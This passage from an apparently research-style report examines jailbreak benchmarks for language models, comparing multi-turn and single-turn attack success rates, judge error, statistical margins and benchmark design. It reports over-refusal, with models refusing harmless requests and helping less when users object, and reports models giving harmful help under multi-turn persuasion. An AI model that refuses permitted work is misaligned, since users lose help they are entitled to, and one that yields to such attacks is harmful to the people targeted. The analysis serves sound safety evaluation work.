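$$\frac{(100-18.10)+(100-73.35)}{2} = 54.3$$

and Nova Lite 53.8. The scores are almost the same, although attacks in conversation succeed two and a half times as often against Gemini. A company that runs a chatbot would do better to look at the multi-turn figure separately.

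### Do company priorities explain the gaps?

Chang and colleagues attribute the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results to the companies' priorities. In their view, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral concentrate on capability and leave protection to the people who deploy their models, while Google emphasizes safety more. After the second study, Cisco reported the same pattern among closed models, with wider gaps at companies whose public statements stress capability.

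The first study gives some support for this. The models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba have gaps of 70 to 73 points, compared with 33 for OpenAI's and 11 for Google's. But Google's model has only one billion parameters, compared with about 20 billion for GPT-OSS-20B and 70 billion for Llama 3.3 70B. A very small model may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as help, and would then look robust for reasons unrelated to safety training. Chang and colleagues suggest testing different sizes of the same model.

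The second study's results don't fit the explanation well. Google has the narrowest gap in the first study and, with Gemini 3 Pro, the widest in the second. Grok's gap is 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on, though xAI's priorities are the same in both cases. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4 has about twice the multi-turn ASR of its Mini and Nano versions.

The gap is also a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety. A model that fails on 60% of single prompts can't have a 70-point gap, and Amazon's models have negative gaps mainly because they did so badly on single prompts. Cisco recommends a manual review for any model with a gap of more than 15 points in either direction. This rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which has the lowest multi-turn ASR of any model tested, but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn ASR is twice as high. The rule is useful for finding models whose two scores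 differ widely, but not for finding the most vulnerable ones.

Chang and colleagues inferred each company's priorities from technical reports while interpreting their results, so they could have found a plausible explanation for many different rankings. A better test of their explanation would classify the priorities before looking at the results and compare models of similar size.

### Open against closed

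Multi-turn ASR averages 64% across the eight open-weight models and 28% across the 15 closed ones. The two averages come from different studies, so their comparability depends on how much the studies have in common.

| | Open-weight study | Closed-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Single prompts per model | 1,024 | 2,006 |
| Multi-turn goals | 96 | Number not stated |
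| Strategies | Five | The same five, plus a sixth left out of the strategy results |
| Attacker | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not named |
| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not named |
| Unit of counting | The conversation, according to the text | The attack, with about 4.8 per conversation |

The strategies are the only clear match between the two studies. The goals may overlap too, because the second study has 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, close to the 96 goals of the first. An "attack" in the second study is an attempt in which the attacker can adapt over several turns, so it is odd for one conversation to contain almost five of them. A "conversation" there probably groups the attempts on one goal, with one attempt for each strategy, but Cisco does not confirm this.

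Even with the same goals, a different attacker or judge could produce a gap of this size. In MT-JailBench, changing only the judge moved some scores by 69 points. The studies also tested models of different ages, and the closed models had more time to benefit from newer safety training.

The two studies even rank the strategies differently. Role-play has the lowest average ASR of the five in the first study, at 61.7%, and the highest in the second, at 29.9%. The difference could come from the models, the attacker or the judge, and the published results aren't enough to separate these causes.

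Only two companies, OpenAI and Google, have models in both studies, and their results conflict. OpenAI's open-weight model has a higher multi-turn ASR (39.66%) than its closed models (12.18% to 24.68%), but Google's open-weight Gemma has a much lower ASR (25.86%) than its closed Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%). The two studies therefore don't reliably show whether closed models are safer, or by how much.

Cisco concludes instead that multi-turn vulnerability is a "structural property" of current models and not a peculiarity of open-weight ones. The high attack success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok support the claim that the problem isn't peculiar to open-weight models, unless the judge was wrong about most of their replies. The claim that no model is immune is harder to establish. A perfectly safe model would get the same 7.89% as Nova 2 Lite if the judge wrongly marked that share of failed attempts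 as successes. Having people label Nova 2 Lite's roughly 37 recorded successes would take little work and show whether any were real.

### Confidence intervals and clustering

A score based on a few hundred attacks would change somewhat if the testers repeated the test with different goals. Cisco expresses this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. For an observed ASR $p$ from $n$ independent attacks, the interval extends in each direction by

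$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The second study averages 466 multi-turn attacks per model, which gives a margin of ±2.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5's score of 11.16% and ±3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6's 16.20%. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is ±4.4 points here. The scores differ by 5.0 points, slightly more than this margin, so Opus 4.5 appears to be more robust even though the two intervals overlap slightly.

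This calculation treats all 466 attacks as independent, but they come from about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, another attack in the same conversation adds less information than one in a new conversation would.

Let $m$ be the number of attacks per conversation and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same conversation. Clustering then multiplies the variance by approximately

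$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 4.8$ and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance is $1 + 3.8 \times 0.5 = 2.9$ times as large. The 466 attacks are then worth about 160 independent ones, and every margin of error is $\sqrt{2.9} \approx 1.7$ times as large. The margin for the difference between the two Claude models becomes ±7.5 points, so the 5-point gap is no longer clear. Any correlation above about 0.08 would make this gap uncertain.

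Larger differences exceed their margins of error. With the same assumed correlation, the effect of reasoning on Grok is 45 points with a margin of about 9, and the gap between Grok without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro is 15 points with a margin of about 8. Cisco also divides the models into three bands, but the support for these divisions is mixed. GPT-5.2, at 23.50%, is in the intermediate band and Opus 4.6, at 16.20%, is in the lower one, yet the 7.3-point gap between them is smaller than its margin of 8.7.

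The order within the lower band means very little. Its eight models range from 7.89% to 16.20%, and only the lowest and highest differ by more than the wider margin. That pair is the most extreme of 28, so its gap could arise by chance even if all eight models were equally robust. If all 15 models were equally robust, about five of their 105 pairs would still appear different at the 95% level.

Cisco can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a correlation. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, draws 97 conversations at random from the 97, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ASR using every attack in the chosen conversations. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for clustering. If several conversations share a goal, Cisco should draw goals instead of conversations. The single prompts may also need to be drawn in groups, because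 some could be variations on one request.

None of these intervals covers errors by the judge.

### Comparing models on the same goals

When testers try the same goals on two models, they can compare the models more precisely by pairing the results goal by goal. Some goals are hard to reach with any model, and pairing removes much of this shared variation.

Suppose attackers try 400 goals once on each of two models, reaching 64 on model A (16%) and 44 on model B (11%). If the calculation ignores the pairing, the 5-point difference has a margin of ±4.7 points. Now suppose that 34 of the goals were reached on both models, 30 only on A and 10 only on B. Only the last two groups, with $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, say anything about the difference, and the margin becomes

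$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{40-1}}{400} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}.$$

Pairing makes the result from the same 800 attacks much clearer. It helps most when the models tend to fail on the same goals, and it doesn't help if their failures are unrelated.

Cisco used the same prompt banks for all 15 closed models, so it could compare any two of them goal by goal. With several attacks per goal, it would first calculate the attack success rate for each model on each goal, then take the difference between the two models. Each goal would then contribute one number, which also accounts for the clustering of attacks within goals. The average of 465.7 attacks per model is not a whole number, so some models must have faced more attacks than others, and the comparison should use only the attacks that both models completed.

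### Cells with five attacks

Dividing the results by category leaves very little data for each model. In most categories, Cisco made five attacks on each model, so the ASR can only be a multiple of 20%. If two attacks succeed, the observed rate is 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If the true rate were 30% for every model, about one model in six would show 0%, and another one in six would show 60% or more. A security team that read these figures as a profile of each model's weaknesses might try to fix problems that don't exist.

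The usual margin-of-error formula fails for such small numbers. With no successes in five attacks, it gives a margin of zero, as though the model were certain to resist every future attack. Cisco warns that its approximation works poorly here and advises readers to treat these results as a reason for further testing.

Combining all 15 models gives 75 attacks in a typical category. Attackers succeeded in 61% of the attacks about murder but in only 4% of the 54 about bomb threats. Chance in the individual attacks can't explain so large a difference, but the difference may still be weak evidence about the categories. Each model had about 97 conversations with about five attacks per conversation, so most categories probably contain one conversation per model, and perhaps just one goal. The murder goal may just have been easy. Checking this would require more goals about murder, and adding models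 would not help.

The strategy results are more reliable, with about 90 attacks per model for each strategy. Within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models are 80 to 89 points apart, which Cisco takes as a reason to publish a separate score for each strategy. However, the overall multi-turn scores are also 80 points apart, so much of the spread within each strategy reflects the overall difference between the models and does not show that each model has its own weak spot.

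### Results for newer models

Developers have replaced many of the models in both studies. Their system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, now often include multi-turn tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, also has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI does not describe those tests as multi-turn, so the 91.5% should not go into a table next to Cisco's figures.

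Anthropic's results show less change between versions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable replies to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Single-turn and multi-turn results again did not change together, this time within one company's evaluations. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. The system prompt used on Anthropic's website improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test.

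Readers can use these reports to follow one company's models over time, but not to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because each company chooses its own goals, attackers and judges. Outside testers are better able to make that comparison. Gray Swan's tracker is one of the few sources that compare late-2026 models from different companies on a common test that includes multi-turn attacks.

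A newer safety index also ranks open-weight and closed models together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced it on 1 December, with Cisco among the partners that supported the index's list of risks. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and one of the index's five parts tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers but tests closed models through their owners' interfaces, so the index does not compare the models alone.

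## What the scores say about robustness

A chatbot would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on any jailbreak benchmark if it refused every message, lost track of every conversation, or knew nothing harmful. A low ASR is good evidence of robustness only if the testers have ruled out these explanations.

### Other reasons for a low score

Suppose the chatbot in the detective-novel example never names the murderer. The tester can run a second conversation of the same form that leads to a fact the chatbot is allowed to reveal, such as the gardener's name. If the chatbot doesn't give that name either, its silence about the murderer is weak evidence that it keeps secrets well. The table lists this control and two others.

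| Possible reason for a low ASR | Control | Result that supports this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses nearly everything | Harmless conversations of the same form | It refuses these too |
| The model can't follow the conversation | The same harmless conversations | Its replies are confused or off the subject |
| The model lacks the knowledge to help | Plain, harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same field | Its answers are wrong or vague |
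| The attacker is too weak | The same attack on a model known to be easy to jailbreak | The attack fails there too |

Testers also need a plain-request baseline, which shows how often the model gives harmful help without any attack.

To see why capability matters, divide a successful attack into three steps. The model has to follow the conversation, be willing to help and be able to help:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{follows}) \times P(\text{willing} \mid \text{follows}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{follows, willing}).$$

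A weak model with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 50% has an ASR of 15%. A stronger model with 95%, 20% and 95% has an ASR of 18%, although its second probability, that of agreeing to help, is only a third as high. If the weak model's developer raised its first and third probabilities to 95% and left the second unchanged, its ASR would rise to 54%.

Some real models may get high safety scores because they can't complete harmful tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran AgentHarm on 18 models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score, 0.89 out of 1, but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The model with the lowest GPQA score got only 0.35 for safety, so low capability doesn't guarantee a good safety score.

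*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe behaviour from incapacity in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general capability correlated at only 0.24 with the study's conditional safety score.

Developers can't rely for long on jailbroken models being incapable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy on science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

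### The cost of refusal over several turns

CarryOnBench, the test by Zheng and colleagues in which users with harmless aims ask harmful-sounding questions, measures what refusals cost. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that the question is for a marketing course. The benchmark has 398 opening questions and 5,970 conversations, and it compares four conditions:

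- the reply to the opening question alone
- the reply when the opening question includes the user's aim
- a conversation in which the user explains the aim at least once
- a conversation in which the user only objects, rephrases the question or makes remarks such as "I see".

The table gives the share of the useful, harmless information that five of the 14 models provided in each condition. The last column gives the share of conversations with a harmful reply, first for the opening reply alone and then for whole conversations with explanations.

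| Model | Opening question | Aim included | Conversation without explanation | Conversation with explanation | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 7.8% → 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 35.7% | 17.8% | 37.0% | 13.9% → 31.1% |
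| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful replies in similar shares of the explained conversations, but GPT-5 mini provided twice as much useful information. A benchmark that measured only harm would not show this difference. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Next were about equally useful, but Qwen3-Next gave a harmful reply more than twice as often.

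The explanations did not cause all of this harm. A conversation's harm score (from 1 to 5) is the highest of any reply, so further replies can raise it but not lower it. Qwen3-Next's average score rose by 1.8 points without the explanations and by 2.4 points with them.

When users explained their purpose, the next reply contained 16.4 percentage points more of the useful information than the model's average. When they objected to a refusal or rephrased the question, the next reply contained 7.1 points less and was no safer. Honest users who complain about a refusal, as many people would, therefore get less help.

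Zheng and colleagues conclude that an initial outright refusal gives no lasting safety advantage. Conversations that began with a refusal reached about the same average harm score (3.0 to 3.3) as those that began with a helpful reply. However, they grouped the conversations by how useful the first reply was, not by how harmful it was. In a separate analysis, the safety of the first reply did predict the safety of the whole conversation, though some of that link is automatic because the first reply counts towards the conversation's maximum score.

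CarryOnBench can't show whether a model is right to believe an explanation. Its users always tell the truth, but an attacker could lie by giving the same explanation. A model that accepted every stated purpose would serve honest users well but be easy to jailbreak. A benchmark therefore needs harmful and harmless conversations that look alike until some detail reveals the difference.

### A paired design

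*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) is a good model for using a plain-request baseline. It is single-turn and covers only eight open-weight models, but a multi-turn benchmark could use the same design. Each model gets 264 harmful "seed" prompts, first as plain requests and then rewritten by jailbreak attacks, and the same judge scores both sets of replies. The resilience gap is the difference between the two shares of safe replies:

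$$\text{RG} = \text{safe}_{\text{plain}} - \text{safe}_{\text{attack}}.$$

Over all eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, which gives a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The seeds come from a public set of about 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons ran on 12 models. It kept prompts that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models and, in each of 11 hazard categories, shortlisted the 75 that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, preferring clear, short requests that attacks could easily transform.

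The judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 on the two parts of the harm standard: legitimisation (treating the harm as acceptable) and enablement (giving practical help). In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, but for privacy and sexual content only the enablement score counts.

MLCommons had people label 859 replies to calibrate the judge. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies, and their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement. The other 819 replies had one reviewer each, so these reliability figures come from only 40 replies.

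The gap averaged 7.57 points overall but differed sharply by model size. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must average about zero. The gap also varied by type of harm. For violent crime, unsafe replies rose from 1.56% (3 of 192) to 16.67%, while for sexual content they fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

The gap measures how much the attacks change a model's behaviour, so it shouldn't be used alone to rank models by safety. A model that goes from 1% unsafe replies to 10% has a larger gap than one that goes from 40% to 42%, but it is much safer under attack.

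### Negative gaps and false alarms

The three models with negative gaps, meaning fewer unsafe replies under attack, were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They may have refused anything in the style of a jailbreak, but MLCommons also suggests that they may not have interpreted the rewritten requests correctly, or that the judge may not have interpreted disguised replies correctly. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

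Applying the same attacks to harmless requests would help explain a model's score. If the model answers a disguised question about baking bread, it can understand requests disguised that way. If it refuses, it is probably reacting to the style, and if it replies with nonsense, it has probably not understood. Reading a sample of the replies to harmful requests would show whether the judge had scored them wrongly. MLCommons says it may test refusals triggered by jailbreak style separately in future.

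Small gaps could also be due to chance. Each model's baseline comes from 264 replies, so a baseline of 11% has a margin of error of almost 4 points. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was only 3.3 points.

The judge is also prone to false alarms. On the calibration replies, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate can't be that high across the whole test, because the judge would then report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if all of them were safe, and the measured rates are only 11% and 19%. The calibration replies were probably harder to judge than most of the replies in the test.

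If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for plain and attacked requests, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}) \times \text{true gap}.$$

Such errors shrink the gap but can't turn a positive gap negative, as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. Errors that differ between the two conditions can distort the gap much more. If the judge wrongly flagged 11% of safe replies to plain requests and 19% of safe replies to attacks, eight perfectly safe models would show a gap of about 8 points. MLCommons found replies to attacks harder to judge, so it needs separate error rates for the two conditions.

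### What a multi-turn version would need

A multi-turn version should give the plain request as many tries as the attack, as in the resampling control. Otherwise, repetition alone could widen the resilience gap.

The benchmark would also need a harmless version of each conversation, with the same number of turns and style of persuasion. For an adaptive attack, the attacker model could pursue a harmless goal under the same rules. Each tested model would then have three results for each goal: the ASR of the plain request, the ASR of the conversation, and the share of harmless conversations in which the model gave a useful answer.

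The human-labelled sample would have to contain whole conversations instead of single replies. The seeds should also include requests that every model refuses when asked plainly. MLCommons' screening removes these requests, but a longer conversation may make the most difference for them.

### Safety scores and general capability

If more capable models automatically did better on a safety benchmark, a developer could present gains in capability as gains in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in their paper of that name. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how that score correlated with the models' results on many safety benchmarks, where higher meant safer.

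Scores on several benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including MT-Bench (0.79), which tests how well models meet human preferences. Jailbreak resistance correlated negatively with capability (−0.31 for human-written jailbreaks, −0.43 for TAP and −0.28 for GCG), so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak.

Later results suggest the opposite. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models with four attacks, including the multi-turn attack Crescendo. The highest ASR against a target generally fell as the target became more capable, and sharply once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker. Panfilov and colleagues cite the safetywashing paper as an earlier example of this trend, but the correlations in that paper's table have the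 opposite sign.

In 2026 Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between capability and jailbreak resistance across 21 models, and a moderate one (0.34) after adding 20 more. The increase could be due to chance. Models with similar capability still differed considerably in safety depending on their developer, so capability alone does not explain the scores.

The direction of the correlation probably depends on the models and attacks tested. A more capable model may be better at recognising harmful intent, but may also be better at following a complicated attack and giving useful help. Benchmark designers should therefore publish the correlation with capability for their own set of models, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

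### Several behaviours in one score

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 single-turn benchmarks and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This is a strong reason to report both refusal rates, as the new index from Artificial Analysis does.

Even refusal of harmful requests may not be a single trait. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items. If one trait explained the results, a statistical model with one dimension should predict them about as well as one with several. But prediction error, measured by log-loss, fell from 0.322 with the best one-dimensional model to 0.258 with a model that had separate dimensions for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright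 requests. Two language models with the same overall ASR may therefore have quite different weaknesses, and one may fail mostly by reproducing copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

The way testers score replies can matter more than the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, pairing each of five benchmarks' prompts with each benchmark's scoring method. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts, though the sample was small. On one set of prompts, the average unsafe rate was 97% with the original scoring method and about 12% with another benchmark's. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model in the middle moved by nine. Large differences between models are therefore more likely than small ones to hold up on another benchmark.

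### How benchmarks age

Once a public benchmark's prompts are in training data and developers have trained their models or filters to stop its attacks, scores can improve even if the models are no safer against new attacks.

Old tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Stewart and colleagues looked at four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every request under a role-play prompt published in 2023, but no model had a perfect score when results were averaged over three published prompts. A test with only the role-play prompt would have suggested that half the models were immune to jailbreaks.

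Adaptive attacks also become outdated if the attacker model stays the same. The findings of Panfilov and colleagues suggest that an old attacker will succeed less often as targets become more capable. The ASR would then fall each year even if people with newer attackers could still jailbreak the models. Replacing the attacker fixes this but means the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, so testers should run both attackers on the same models for at least one round.

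To check whether a model was trained on the published prompts, testers can write a new set of goals with the same topics and difficulty. If older models have an ASR of 30% on both sets, and a new model has 5% on the published set and 25% on the new one, most of its apparent improvement is limited to the published prompts.

### Secret test sets and outside checks

MLCommons keeps its attacks, rewritten prompts and judge configuration secret so that developers can't train against them and attackers can't use them. It publishes the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and the combined results. The seeds come from a public set, so a developer could train a model to refuse those requests in their plain form, which would lower the baseline and might widen the resilience gap.

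Keeping a test set secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could identify the harmless requests in Chu and colleagues' study only because they could read the prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders have to trust that the designers checked well for harmless requests. They also can't rerun the test or try another judge on the same replies.

MLCommons offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to the full records. One of its member organisations has used this access to review the attack code. A review by people with no role in the project would be more convincing, especially if they could choose which replies to read and publish their findings without approval.

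For a benchmark that companies use to make decisions, a secret test set with independent auditors is probably better than a fully public one, because a public test loses its value once developers train on it. The designers can still publish a practice set drawn in the same way, so anyone can judge the quality of the requests. If models do much better on the practice set than on the secret one, this also suggests that developers have trained on the practice set.

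### Benchmark scores and real misuse

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* uses "predictive validity" for whether scores support claims about future behaviour, and "ecological validity" for whether they support claims about behaviour in real use. The most important evidence for a jailbreak benchmark's validity would be that models with a higher ASR cause more harm through misuse.

None of the studies above tests this, and perhaps no published study does. They compare benchmarks with other benchmarks, capability tests or simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues say that none of their outside measures estimates harm from deployed models.

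Such a study would be difficult because the amount of misuse also depends on how many attempts attackers make. If they make a million attempts on a popular model with an ASR of 10%, they succeed 100,000 times. With 50,000 attempts on a less popular model with an ASR of 40%, they succeed 20,000 times. Researchers would need to know the number of attempts as well as successes.

Companies that run closed models could estimate both from their logs, but would miss any attempts their monitoring doesn't detect. Nobody has such logs for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. A first study could compare successive versions of one company's closed model and test whether a lower ASR before release predicts a lower rate of successful misuse afterwards. The company would have to apply the same monitoring to each version, since better detection would make a safer model appear to be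 misused more often.
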